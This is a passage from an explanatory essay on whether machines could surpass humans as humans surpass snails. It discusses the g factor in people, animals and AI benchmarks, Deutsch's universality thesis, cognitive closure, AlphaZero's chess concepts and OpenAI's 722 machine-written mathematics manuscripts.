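| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Cleo | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Dan | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The correlation between two tests is a number from −1 to 1 that is positive if people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. For vocabulary and arithmetic, we subtract the test's average of 2.5 from each person's mark, multiply each person's two differences together and add the results to get 2.25 + 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 2. We then divide by 5, the sum of the squared differences on either test, to get 0.4. The other two pairs of tests also have a correlation of 0.4. When every correlation is positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

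The next step is to find the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. This weighted total is the first principal component. Our three tests are equally correlated, so they get equal weights and the component is simply the total mark. For K tests that all have the same correlation r, its share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K,

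which here is 1.8/3, or 60%. With real tests the correlations differ, so a computer has to find the weights. Factor analysis is a related method that tries to separate what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each one. If one component or factor dominates, researchers call it the general factor, or g.

Even when the first component accounts for 60%, the total can hide differences between people. Ben, Cleo and Dan have the same total, although each is weakest at a different test. Under the formula, the percentage also depends on the number of tests. Three completely unrelated tests give a first component of 33%, and ten give 10%, so percentages from test batteries of different lengths are hard to compare.

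### Is g a cause or a summary?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. He also cites evidence that independently designed test batteries give general factors that correlate above 0.95 with one another. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, put the share of variance at around 40%, and report that g predicts health and success at school and work better than specific abilities do on their own.

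The pattern among people is well established, but psychologists disagree about its cause. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Charles Spearman, who discovered the positive manifold, thought the cause was a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen suggested processing speed or the efficiency of neurons, and others have proposed a particular network in the brain.

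Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations between test scores don't need a single cause. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests would explain about 55% of the variance in scores, well within the range found in human data, even though there is very likely no ability that all ten use. According to another theory, mutualism, mental processes start out independent in childhood and become correlated because they help one another develop. For example, a child who reads better learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

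The dispute matters for Hawking's comparison. If g were processing speed, a machine could have more of what makes some people score higher than others, and we could measure how much more. If Thomson or the mutualists are right, g summarises many things, and there may be no single thing for a machine to have more of. We can't settle the dispute from the correlations alone, because all these theories predict them.

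### General factors in animals

*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that researchers have reported a general factor in primates, mice, dogs and some birds. In mice, the factor accounts for 23 to 44% of the variance in test scores, according to *A Modular Mind*. Burkart and colleagues conclude that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they want more tests of whether the statistical factor reflects reasoning and flexible behavior, especially in primates.

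The correlations behind these factors are weak. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If six tasks all had that correlation, the first component would account for 32% of the variance by the formula above. Six unrelated tasks would already give 17%, so weak correlations can produce a figure that looks close to the human one.

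Small samples make the problem worse. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that such research typically tests fewer than 20 animals. With 20 animals, scores on two unrelated tasks will often show a chance correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction, and the first component reflects some of these chance correlations.

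A strong factor could also have a narrow cause. If every task in a battery rewards an animal for learning which color or place goes with food, animals that are good at this will do well on all of them. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, lists this among the main criticisms of the animal evidence. Not every species shows the pattern either. Aellen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that cleaner fish have no general factor. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) reanalysed the data in response, in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability*.

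All of this concerns differences between animals of the same species. A comparison between species would have to treat each species as one data point, and the result could be different. For example, in each of two bird species, the birds that remember hiding places best might also be the best at opening puzzle boxes. But the first species, which lives on hidden food, might have a much better memory than the second, and the second might be much better at opening boxes. Each species would then have a general factor, even though there was a trade-off between memory and box-opening across the two species.

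Researchers have also found general factors at the species level, but the evidence becomes ambiguous when their approach mixes differences between species with differences within them, according to *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species* (Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues, 2017), one of several replies to Burkart and colleagues. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) raised concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability at all. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". If this is right, a strong general factor within a species reveals little about how its members think, let alone how they compare with another species.

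### General factors in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested 591 language models this way and found a strong general factor. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. Krakauer ran the analysis on models released between 2019 and 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) followed.

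| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

These shares are higher than those for people, but each study has weaknesses. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had scores on all five benchmarks. Zhu's 96 entries cover 89 models, because some appear more than once at different settings. Zhu's results are similar to those of Haznitrama and colleagues, but both studies took their scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

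Krakauer also grouped the models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks, one each for general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. The last four included the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer concludes that AI is becoming more specialised, though it still has a general factor.

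That may be true, but four models can't establish it, and he says they are too few to confirm the change in structure statistically. When he pooled the models from all periods, the share stayed above 90%.

After he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24, but the method alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so what remains of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that models differ in more than overall strength.

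Zhu also tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for about 77% of the differences between models, and three separate factors accounted for 81%. The three factors' advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. This suggests that a single number captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them.

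### Why the models' scores go together

In a group of children aged 3 to 18, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size, because older children know more words and have bigger feet. Psychologists therefore compare children of the same age. AI models released over several years are like children of mixed ages, since later ones tend to be better at everything.

Pooling old and new models can produce a general factor even if neither group has one. Suppose half the models in a study are old and half are new, and benchmark scores are uncorrelated within each half. If the new models lead by six within-group standard deviations on every benchmark, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.9 across all the models, and the first principal component of five benchmarks explains 92% of the variance. Pooling people and snails on tests that people do far better would also produce a general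 factor, even if none existed within either species.

Release date doesn't explain the whole pattern in real models. Krakauer predicted the scores of his 19 models from their release dates and analysed only the differences between actual and predicted scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Correcting for date lowered the factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to be sure of any drop. Zhu also points out that newer models really are better, so the correction removes some genuine ability along with the effect of release date.

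Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for each model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. The analysis also suggested keeping five factors rather than one.

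A sample of thousands of models also contains fewer independent data points than its size suggests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries on the leaderboard Kearns used are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Even unrelated models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may lead them to do well on the same benchmarks. Companies also try to improve on all the benchmarks they know will affect their reputations.

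A factor analysis can't find an ability that none of its benchmarks measure. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. In people, Raven's correlates so strongly with g that psychologists often use it in place of a whole battery of tests. In the models, scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with average performance on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and some may have misread the pictures. But if researchers had included more tests like this one, they might well have found a weaker general factor.

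### A cheetah and a crane

Even a perfect general factor would describe only differences within the group tested. For example, if people who sprint well also tend to lift weights well, we could extract a factor called athletic ability and use it to rank people. But it wouldn't help us rank a cheetah against a construction crane, since one is better at sprinting and the other at lifting.

We could still put both of them into the formula. Say that people sprint at 7 meters per second on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and lift 60 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 20. A cheetah runs at 28 meters per second and, let's suppose, can lift 40 kilograms. The crane doesn't run at all, but it lifts 10,000 kilograms. We add up how many standard deviations each is above or below the human average:

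| | Running | Lifting, in kilograms | Total | Lifting, as ratios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | +21 | −1 | +20 | −1 | +20 |
| Crane | −7 | +497 | +490 | +15 | +8 |

The crane is far more athletic than the cheetah when lifting is measured in kilograms. The second pair of columns measures lifting by ratios, so that each standard deviation multiplies the weight by about 1.4, and the cheetah then comes out as more athletic. The choice would hardly matter among people, because nearly everyone lifts between 20 and 100 kilograms and the two methods give similar rankings in that range. The rankings can differ outside it, and we can't determine from the human data which method to use.

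*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes the g factor as "populational", meaning it is a feature of the sample and doesn't measure how general any one agent is. It adds that the ability scores psychologists estimate from test answers are relative to the population they used, so scores from two populations aren't properly comparable even if both took the same tests.

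Correlations between abilities in a population also need not hold for a being from outside it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) discusses scores for ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, on which 100% represents a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 58% but scored 0% for storing long-term memories. Hardly anyone has such a profile apart from people with severe amnesia, so a psychologist who knew only a person's other scores could safely assume that the person's memory worked. The same assumption would have been wrong for GPT-5. This is another case of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

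Similar scores can also have different causes. In another test by Haznitrama and colleagues, 11 people and 10 models searched boxes for hidden tokens. The people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and they scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they had a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, although the text contained no new information. So a factor based on such tests might reflect memory in people and the ability to use pictures in models.

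### Order without distance

The correlations between test scores give the comparability claim some support. People who do better on one test usually do better on others, and the pattern is even stronger among AI models, so different reasonable ways of weighting the tests will mostly produce similar rankings. We can say that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 without first agreeing on how much programming counts. The correlations also make the single number in the Epoch index a sensible approximation of a model's overall capability.

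This doesn't carry over to comparisons between a snail, a human and a machine, because a general factor found within one of these groups doesn't cover the others. Those comparisons still require dominance, or something close to it, across the tasks we care about, whether or not human scores on those tasks correlate.

Correlations give much less support to the size claim, because they don't depend on a group's average score. If Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan each gained ten marks on every test, every correlation would stay at 0.4, the first component would still account for 60%, and each person would be as far from the group's average as before. Hawking's sentence is about distances between groups, which this method doesn't measure.

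Within a group, a factor gives each member a score, and we can subtract one score from another, but the unit depends on the sample. Krakauer put his 19 models on a scale from 0 for the weakest, Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 and GPT-4 scored 58, so GPT-4 is 44 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42 below o1-preview. The scores are based on weighted sums of percentages on five benchmarks, so the second gap may look smaller than the first only because the strongest models were already close to 100% on some of the benchmarks.

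## Whether there could be understanding that humans cannot follow

The universality thesis is the claim that human minds, given enough time and memory, can understand anything that any other mind can. If it is true, no machine could exceed humans in what it can understand as humans exceed snails.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, defends the thesis in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces the main passages, and he restated the argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

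1. The human brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. People can overcome limits of speed and memory with pencils, computers and, eventually, additions to the brain.
3. People are also universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation.
4. So a machine could exceed us only in speed and memory, and only until we used the same technology ourselves.

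Deutsch was responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can help us as pencil and paper always have. Otherwise, he says, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation we could reach. Deutsch thinks this claim is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", and no better supported than the myth of Persephone.

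Deutsch told Patel that if an alien or a machine had special hardware for concepts we lack, that hardware would itself be a computer. A part of the brain affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing chemical concentrations. An artificial device that worked out which signals to send could do the same job, so a person who lacked that part could have the device instead.

### A ceiling on computers

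The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a similar argument. In an older blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepts that superhuman AI is compatible with the laws of physics. But he has trouble with the idea that future AIs would be "no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs", or to mice, fish or snails.

His reason comes from the theory of computation. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it cannot check whether a run of a's of any length is followed by equally many b's. A Turing machine can, because it also has an unlimited tape to write on. Adding more tapes, even a thousand, does not extend its abilities again, because one tape can hold the contents of them all. Mathematicians can define more powerful machines, but nobody knows how to build one.

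Above a certain threshold, every computer can imitate every other, although some are slower. Aaronson grants that a person who thought 10,000 times as fast as we do would be impressive. We would need about 14 months to go through an hour of that person's thinking, but we could still follow it, in what he calls "extreme slow motion".

### Running a program and understanding it

The claim about computers does little to distinguish people from snails, because a universal computer can be very simple. Computer scientists have designed universal Turing machines with fewer than 30 rules, and a pond snail has about 20,000 neurons. With the right wiring and an unlimited tape, those neurons would be more than enough to make a universal computer.

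DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, faced a version of this objection about ants in *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid*. DragonGod believes that a shift to universal learning happened somewhere between honeybees and humans, and that there won't be another such shift. DragonGod even doubts that the idea of a mind as far above humans as humans are above ants is coherent. The reply to the objection is that universal learning depends on the brain's software rather than its hardware. That seems right, but then Aaronson's theorem, which is about hardware, can't show that humans have the right software. The argument therefore depends mostly on Deutsch's claim that we are universal explainers.

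Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. Suppose a machine needs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce each word of an explanation. A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would take about 31,700 years to produce a word. With unlimited time and paper, the person could work through the whole explanation and still have no idea what it was about. One commenter on the Deutsch post makes the same point with the Ackermann function, whose values soon become unimaginably large. He could perhaps calculate one of these values with an endless notebook, but doing so would not help him understand it.

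Deutsch defends the claim about explaining separately from the claim about computing. But Turing gave a precise definition of computing and proved that one machine could run the programs of all the others, and nobody has a comparable definition of explaining. An explainer also has to come up with the explanation, while a universal computer runs programs that someone gives it. We can't infer from the ability to run any program that people can come up with explanations without limit.

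Universality can also be limited to a domain. A commenter on DragonGod's post compares languages with ways of writing numbers. Our digits are universal for whole numbers because they can express any of them, but they can't express a half until someone adds a notation for fractions. If human thought had a similar limit, it could be one of the blind spots that LeCun says we can't see.

### Where the threshold would be

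If universality is all or nothing, there should be a point at which minds acquire it. In a national literacy survey, 21 to 24% of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people are universal explainers if they can't come up with quantum computing.

Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, the cause must be software. He compared people who can't read a driver's license with his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. People who had to emigrate often learned languages they had never meant to speak. He thinks people who can't read a license could likewise learn to, and could then learn quantum computing if they acquired the culture it depends on.

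Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that people's hardware differs. Deutsch answered that parents might be responding to some trait the twins share that nobody has thought to measure. That is possible, but it makes the thesis very hard to test, because whenever someone fails to understand something, a defender can say that the person lacked motivation or background.

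Deutsch also accepts that software can be genetic, and he told Patel that an ape could probably have a human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. By that standard, an ape could also understand quantum theory, but only after changes that made it a different sort of ape. The universality thesis is therefore interesting only if people can understand everything without a comparable change.

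Gradual progress in AI is another problem for the idea of a sharp threshold. Deutsch expected AI to arrive in "a jump to universality", and wrote that chatbots that got better at imitating people would not be getting closer to thinking. But the models that now write research mathematics came from a long series of improvements to models that predict text. Deutsch could reply that these models still don't explain anything, but then he would need a test that human mathematicians pass and the models fail.

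### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Deutsch's argument allows the first two, but rules out the third if it means permanently exceeding what people could understand.

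Bostrom points out that a mind in any of these three categories could eventually build the other two kinds, so the categories differ less than they seem to. For example, a fast mind with enough time could design a better one. If humans can build any of them, we too can reach whatever they reach, but only by having something else do the thinking.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a mind that was merely faster than a human's would be only weakly superhuman. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it wouldn't, though he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

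Vinge's dog shows that speed can't make up for a missing ability, but not that humans are missing one. Deutsch can agree about the dog, since he thinks dogs are below the threshold and humans are above it. Anyone who believes in quality superintelligence needs some reason to think that humans lack an ability too.

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagined a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times as fast as the original. With the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would have a thousand years' worth of Einstein's thoughts. Aaronson thinks that if we added fast copies of other great scientists and artists, people would have little left to do except understand their work and put it to use. He wrote that the copies' lead over us would not be exactly like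 our lead over chimpanzees, but "not exactly unlike it either".

The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that speed is of limited use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search, then searching a thousand times faster covers only about ten more bits. He said that searching the right part of the space is what matters. He also said that fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments, a point MIRI had conceded to Davis.

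Aaronson answered that his simulated Einstein already has the real Einstein's talent for looking in the right place, and that the speed is added to it. This is a good reply to the point about searching, but not to the one about experiments. It also shows how much Aaronson can argue without assuming any new kind of understanding, since the real Einstein could have had all the fast Einstein's thoughts if he had lived for a thousand years.

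### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, gave the best-known argument that some things are beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A rat's mind may be closed to something a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to something we can grasp.

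McGinn thinks humans cannot understand the explanation of consciousness. He assumes that some property of the brain produces it, but argues that we have no way to form a concept of that property. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about the brain through observation, but neither method gives us access to both. When we infer hidden causes from what we observe in brains, he argues, we only need to infer more physical causes. He therefore thinks the property is natural but beyond the reach of our methods.

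This is one answer to Deutsch's charge about the supernatural. Electricity isn't supernatural just because a rat can't understand it. A limit on what we can explain would be a fact about us, and it could have an ordinary explanation that some other mind understands.

Even so, McGinn hasn't shown that we have such a limit. Physicists have formed concepts of electrons and curved spacetime, which nobody can perceive or find by introspection, so he may underestimate what inference can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, let alone answer them. We understand the question of how brains produce consciousness well enough to argue about it. This makes consciousness a doubtful example of closure, although understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we could understand the answer. The most worrying cases would be questions we can't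 ask, and no one can give an example of those.

### Proofs that nobody could read

Some proofs are already too long for anyone to read. In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number could be colored red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple was all one color. These triples are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where a² + b² = c². Using a computer, they proved that such a coloring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A person reading 1,000 characters a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 1.1 million years to finish it.

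We can understand the question, the method and the answer, and we can check any line of the proof. A second program can check every line. But we have no reason for the answer that we could hold in our heads, beyond the fact that every case confirms it. The computer has no such reason either, so the proof is not an example of machine understanding that we can't share.

A statement whose proof is very long can have a short explanation. Using an idea of Kurt Gödel's, logicians can write a version of "This statement has no proof shorter than 10^100 symbols" in a standard system of arithmetic. If the statement were false, it would have a proof shorter than that, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true. The system can prove it too, by checking every shorter string of symbols, but that proof needs at least 10^100 symbols. We could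 explain why the statement is true in a few lines because we reasoned about the system from outside.

This gives Deutsch's side some support, since the right idea may reduce a thousand lifetimes of apparent work to an afternoon. But such an idea may not exist, or may be too big for a human mind to hold. An explanation might make perfect sense to a mind that can consider a thousand things at once, but look like a series of unrelated steps to one that can consider only a few.

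DragonGod answers that pen and paper let us get around the limits of working memory. They do help us store things, but a commenter on the Deutsch post points out that Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because the important points ended up back in his head, where he could reason with them further. If the important points never fit in a person's head, the person and the paper might together contain an explanation that the person doesn't understand. People usually solve this by grouping many details into one idea, as a chess player sees a castled king instead of several separate pieces. Whether this always works is much the same question as whether the universality thesis is true.

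### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess can be used to test whether people can follow a machine that plays better than they do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

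AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with inferior lines it had considered. If z⁺ stands for the numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior line, they looked for weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

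while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible, so that most were zero. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) They could then find other positions where the same weights picked out AlphaZero's plan, and use these as puzzles.

To find out whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. This student had to disagree with the finished program on most of the puzzles, a requirement that eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers then kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

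*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

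| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, White would be lost. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas clever, but also "not natural" and hard to spot.

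The study is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If studying had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The study had no comparison group, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may just have made the players look for stranger moves in general.

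If the players did learn the ideas, their relation to AlphaZero is quite unlike a snail's relation to us. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, but grandmasters could learn some of its ideas from a handful of examples, while no number of examples would teach a snail chess. The study doesn't show whether AlphaZero has other ideas that people could never learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach. The 97.6% of concepts they discarded don't show that it does, because many may have been useless, already familiar or relevant to only one position.

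Choosing the right move is also weaker evidence of understanding than explaining why it's right. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle, but they warn that their explanation may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the concept's examples have in common.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now face a much larger version of the same problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and most results took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

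Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A successful Lean check is very good evidence that the formal statement is true. People still have to make sure that it means what the paper says, and they don't learn from the check why the statement is true.

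In the days after the release, mathematicians had not confirmed the main results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's outside advisory group confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with OpenAI's warning that proofs without a formal check may contain errors.

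In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports a wider worry that the proofs may not be clear enough for others to build on.

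These complaints don't show that the ideas are beyond human understanding. Bad writing can make a simple idea unintelligible, and human mathematicians write badly too. Experts needed about three years to accept Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003, so a few days is far too little time to judge whether people can understand these proofs. OpenAI has promised clearer papers, and people edited the one on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read. It will support Deutsch's view if mathematicians can turn most of these proofs into explanations they can teach to students, and count against it if they keep failing with proofs that other machines can readily use to solve new problems.

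The release does show how people could fall behind even if they can understand everything. If an expert needed three months to understand each of the 372 families, understanding them all would take 93 years of work. At three hours per family, the computing would take about 47 days. If the model continued at that rate, mathematicians would have to keep adding experts to keep up, or accept that nobody would read most of what it proved.

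### What would count as evidence

To establish the universality thesis, Deutsch's side would need to say what explaining is and why a mind that can explain some things must be able to explain everything. Past successes aren't enough, because they include only things we could understand, and we could have had them even if other things were beyond us.

People who believe in closure have the opposite difficulty, because they can't describe an idea that no human can have. But they could look for its effects. Suppose one machine can teach an idea to another with a short set of examples, and the second machine then makes better predictions that people can check. If the best human experts studied the same examples for years, with any tools they wanted, and still didn't improve, that would be good evidence that the idea was closed to them. Researchers could try this with the methods of Schut and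 colleagues, by looking for chess concepts that a weak program learns quickly and grandmasters never learn. A defender of universality could always ask for more time, but that reply would become less convincing with each failure.

At present there is no clear example of an idea that machines understand and people can't. There is also no proof that such an idea is impossible, and the argument from universal computers doesn't supply one.

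If the universality thesis is true, machines could not have kinds of understanding that are permanently closed to us, as language is closed to snails, so Hawking's comparison is false if it is read that way. But machines could still be further ahead of us than we are ahead of snails in what they can do in a given time. Suppose a person could answer ten of 100 scientific questions in a career, and each of the other 90 would take between one career and a thousand. A snail can't answer any. A machine that works a thousand times as fast as a person, and does not have to wait for experiments, could answer any one of the 100 within one career. If we count the questions each could answer within that time, the human leads the snail by 10 and the machine leads the human by 90. Without a time limit, the human can answer all 100, and the machine has no lead.

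The figures depend on the list, but the difference comes from the deadline, whichever long questions we choose. One commenter on DragonGod's post draws a similar conclusion. He agrees that no intelligence above ours differs from it in kind, but still thinks the comparison with ants gives a fairly good idea of how much more a superintelligence could get done.

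## How far above human performance the limits lie

A machine can far exceed people at a task only if people are far from the best possible performance. Physics allows computers that are much faster and larger than brains. How far they could outperform people depends on the task, and at some tasks people already do as well as anything could.

### Brains and machines

The fastest human nerve fibers carry signals at about 120 meters per second. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, more than a million times as fast. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times per second, while circuits in an ordinary computer chip switch billions of times per second.

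Slow signals also limit the size of a brain, because signals between distant parts take longer to arrive. At 100 meters per second, a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel the 15 centimeters from one end of a human brain to the other. In the same time, a signal in optical fiber travels 300 kilometers, so a machine the size of a small country could pass signals between its ends as quickly as a brain does.

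A machine can also use much more power than a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data center that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

Today's machines need that power because they are probably less efficient than brains. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. Researchers based these estimates on counts of neurons and synapses, extrapolations from simulations of small parts of the brain, and comparisons between speech-recognition programs and the part of the brain that handles sound. Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed such estimates for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 700 watts. If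 Hutter's figures are right, the chip uses 35 to 350 times as much energy as the brain to do the same amount of work.

### The Landauer bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this gives

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

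A machine with a brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

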